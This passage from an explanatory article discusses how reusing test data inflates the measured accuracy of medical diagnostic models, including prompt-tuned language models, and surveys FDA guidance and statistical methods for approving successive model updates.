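Two of these protections are weaker for a diagnostic model. It usually chooses between two answers, so learning that one is wrong reveals the right one, and Feldman and colleagues find that two-class problems are the easiest to overfit. The test sets are also far smaller. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of more than 250,000 fixed models to within one percentage point. With 1,000 patients, the measured accuracy of even a single, equally accurate model would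 be off by more than a point nearly half the time.

The exceptions in the Kaggle analysis look much like medical data. One competition had a public test set of 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as adaptive overfitting, because small samples also make scores noisy. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. By comparison, the IDx-DR trial had complete results for 819 people.

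Results from medical imaging competitions support this caution, although they mostly show noise. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared public and private scores in eight such competitions on Kaggle. In several, the winner's lead over the models at the edge of the top tenth was no larger than the usual difference between a model's public and private scores. In those competitions, dozens of other models might have served a hospital as well as the winner.

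The similarity between successive models should still reduce overfitting to the test data in medicine. A company that tests three versions of a model also learns far less about that data than Kaggle competitors learn from 30,000 submissions. Nobody has measured how much adaptive reuse of test data inflates the scores of commercial diagnostic models, because companies do not publish their failed versions.

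### Language models used for diagnosis

Developers can adapt a general language model to diagnosis without training it, by writing instructions called a prompt. Each prompt is a candidate model, because a change of wording can change the diagnosis. If 50 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best score on 100 cases will average 84.5%. If the developers rewrite the prompt to correct the cases the model got wrong, they are reusing the data adaptively, and the bias can be larger.

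They can avoid this by setting some cases aside until they have finished the prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed prompts for GPT-4 to answer multiple-choice medical questions, and set aside a fifth of the questions. Average accuracy was 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on those they had set aside, so there was no sign that they had overfitted the prompts.

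A second problem, which that check cannot detect, is that the test questions may have been in the model's original training data. Exam questions and published case reports are on the internet, often with the answers. Suppose a model can diagnose 70% of new cases but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test cases. It will score 77.5%. Splitting the cases at random does not help, because both parts will contain memorised cases.

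Using recent cases is a partial solution. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reserved the 56 most recent for the final test. With so few cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The solution is also temporary, because cases that were new to the models of 2025 may be in the training data of those released in 2026. A model that can search the web may also find the published answer.

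Unpublished hospital records are safer, as long as the model isn't given the later notes that reveal the diagnosis. The developers also need to record exactly which version of the language model they tested. If another company runs the language model and replaces it with a newer version, the diagnostic model has changed even if the prompt is the same.

### What the FDA asks of updated devices

The FDA has addressed the reuse of test data most directly for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of how well clinicians perform with such software, and a companion document covers the software's own accuracy. Both have a section on reusing test data. Neither document applies to software that gives a diagnosis, but their advice is easy to transfer to it.

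The FDA accepts that data are hard to collect, but warns that companies may tune their software to the test cases, even unintentionally. It says a company that wants to reuse cases should keep them behind a "firewall", so that the people who develop the algorithm see only summary results. The company should also draw each test set at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limit how often it uses any one case, log every access, and retire images from outdated equipment.

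These controls reduce what developers can learn, as the Ladder does, but without a numerical guarantee. The voting trick works from summary results, so the limit on repeated use matters as much as the firewall. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a simpler routine for successive rounds of testing, in which developers keep several test sets and turn each one into validation data after using it.

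Since the FDA began authorising predetermined change control plans, companies have had more reason to test updates often. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. A company that plans to retrain a model every three months therefore has to explain where it will get the test patients for each version.

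### Approving one update after another

Statisticians at the FDA have studied this problem for several years. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) examines how developers can overfit to a fixed test set as they update an algorithm. Gossmann and colleagues later worked on a version of the reusable holdout for the AUC. But Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including Gossmann, consider existing methods of this kind impractical for many uses because they need either huge test sets or a great deal of noise (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022).

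Feng and colleagues instead reveal only whether each update is approved, which makes it possible to count every model the developers might have built. The first update is fixed before any results are known. The second can depend on whether the first was approved, so it has two possible versions, and the third has four. Over 15 updates there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible models, although the developers will build only 15 of them.

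A Bonferroni correction for all 32,767 possible models is valid however the developers react to the results. At an overall false-positive risk of 2.5%, it requires a Z of 4.81 for each update, compared with 2.94 for 15 models fixed in advance. For 80% power on any one update, the test set would need about four times as many patients as a study of a single model. This is expensive, but less so than recruiting 15 separate test sets.

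Feng and colleagues reduce the correction for reusing the test data in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted risk goes to later updates. This is safe because a correct approval uses none of the risk, and after a false approval the error has already happened. They also allow for the correlation between successive versions of the model. One of their methods requires the company to describe beforehand how it would update the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction.

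In one simulation, the original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, looking for ones that would pass. With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of runs. On average, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 on the test data, when it had really fallen by 0.025. All the corrected methods kept the risk of a false approval at 10%.

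A second simulation had 800 test cases and a developer whose updates were mostly real improvements. The plain Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, and the final model had an average AUC of 0.75. The best new method approved 5.5 updates on average, and the final model had an average AUC of 0.80. An overly strict correction can therefore also leave patients with a worse model. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records used to predict dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

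A device can also get worse without overfitting. Suppose a regulator lets each update be up to two percentage points less accurate than the version before it, to allow for changes that make the software faster or cheaper. If each update lowers the true accuracy by one point, the device will be ten points less accurate after ten updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this "bio-creep" and develop policies that limit it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Comparing each update with the original model as well as the latest one makes this decline much easier to detect.

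Old test data cannot show whether an update works for a patient population that has changed since the first study. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a cycle that uses new patients each time. The company proposes and locks an update, the latest monitoring data determine which locked version to approve, and the company then collects another batch of data. However, monitoring data are only useful as test data if the patients also undergo the reference standard. If only patients with a positive result see a specialist, the data will contain almost none of the cases the model missed, and the model's sensitivity will look close to perfect.
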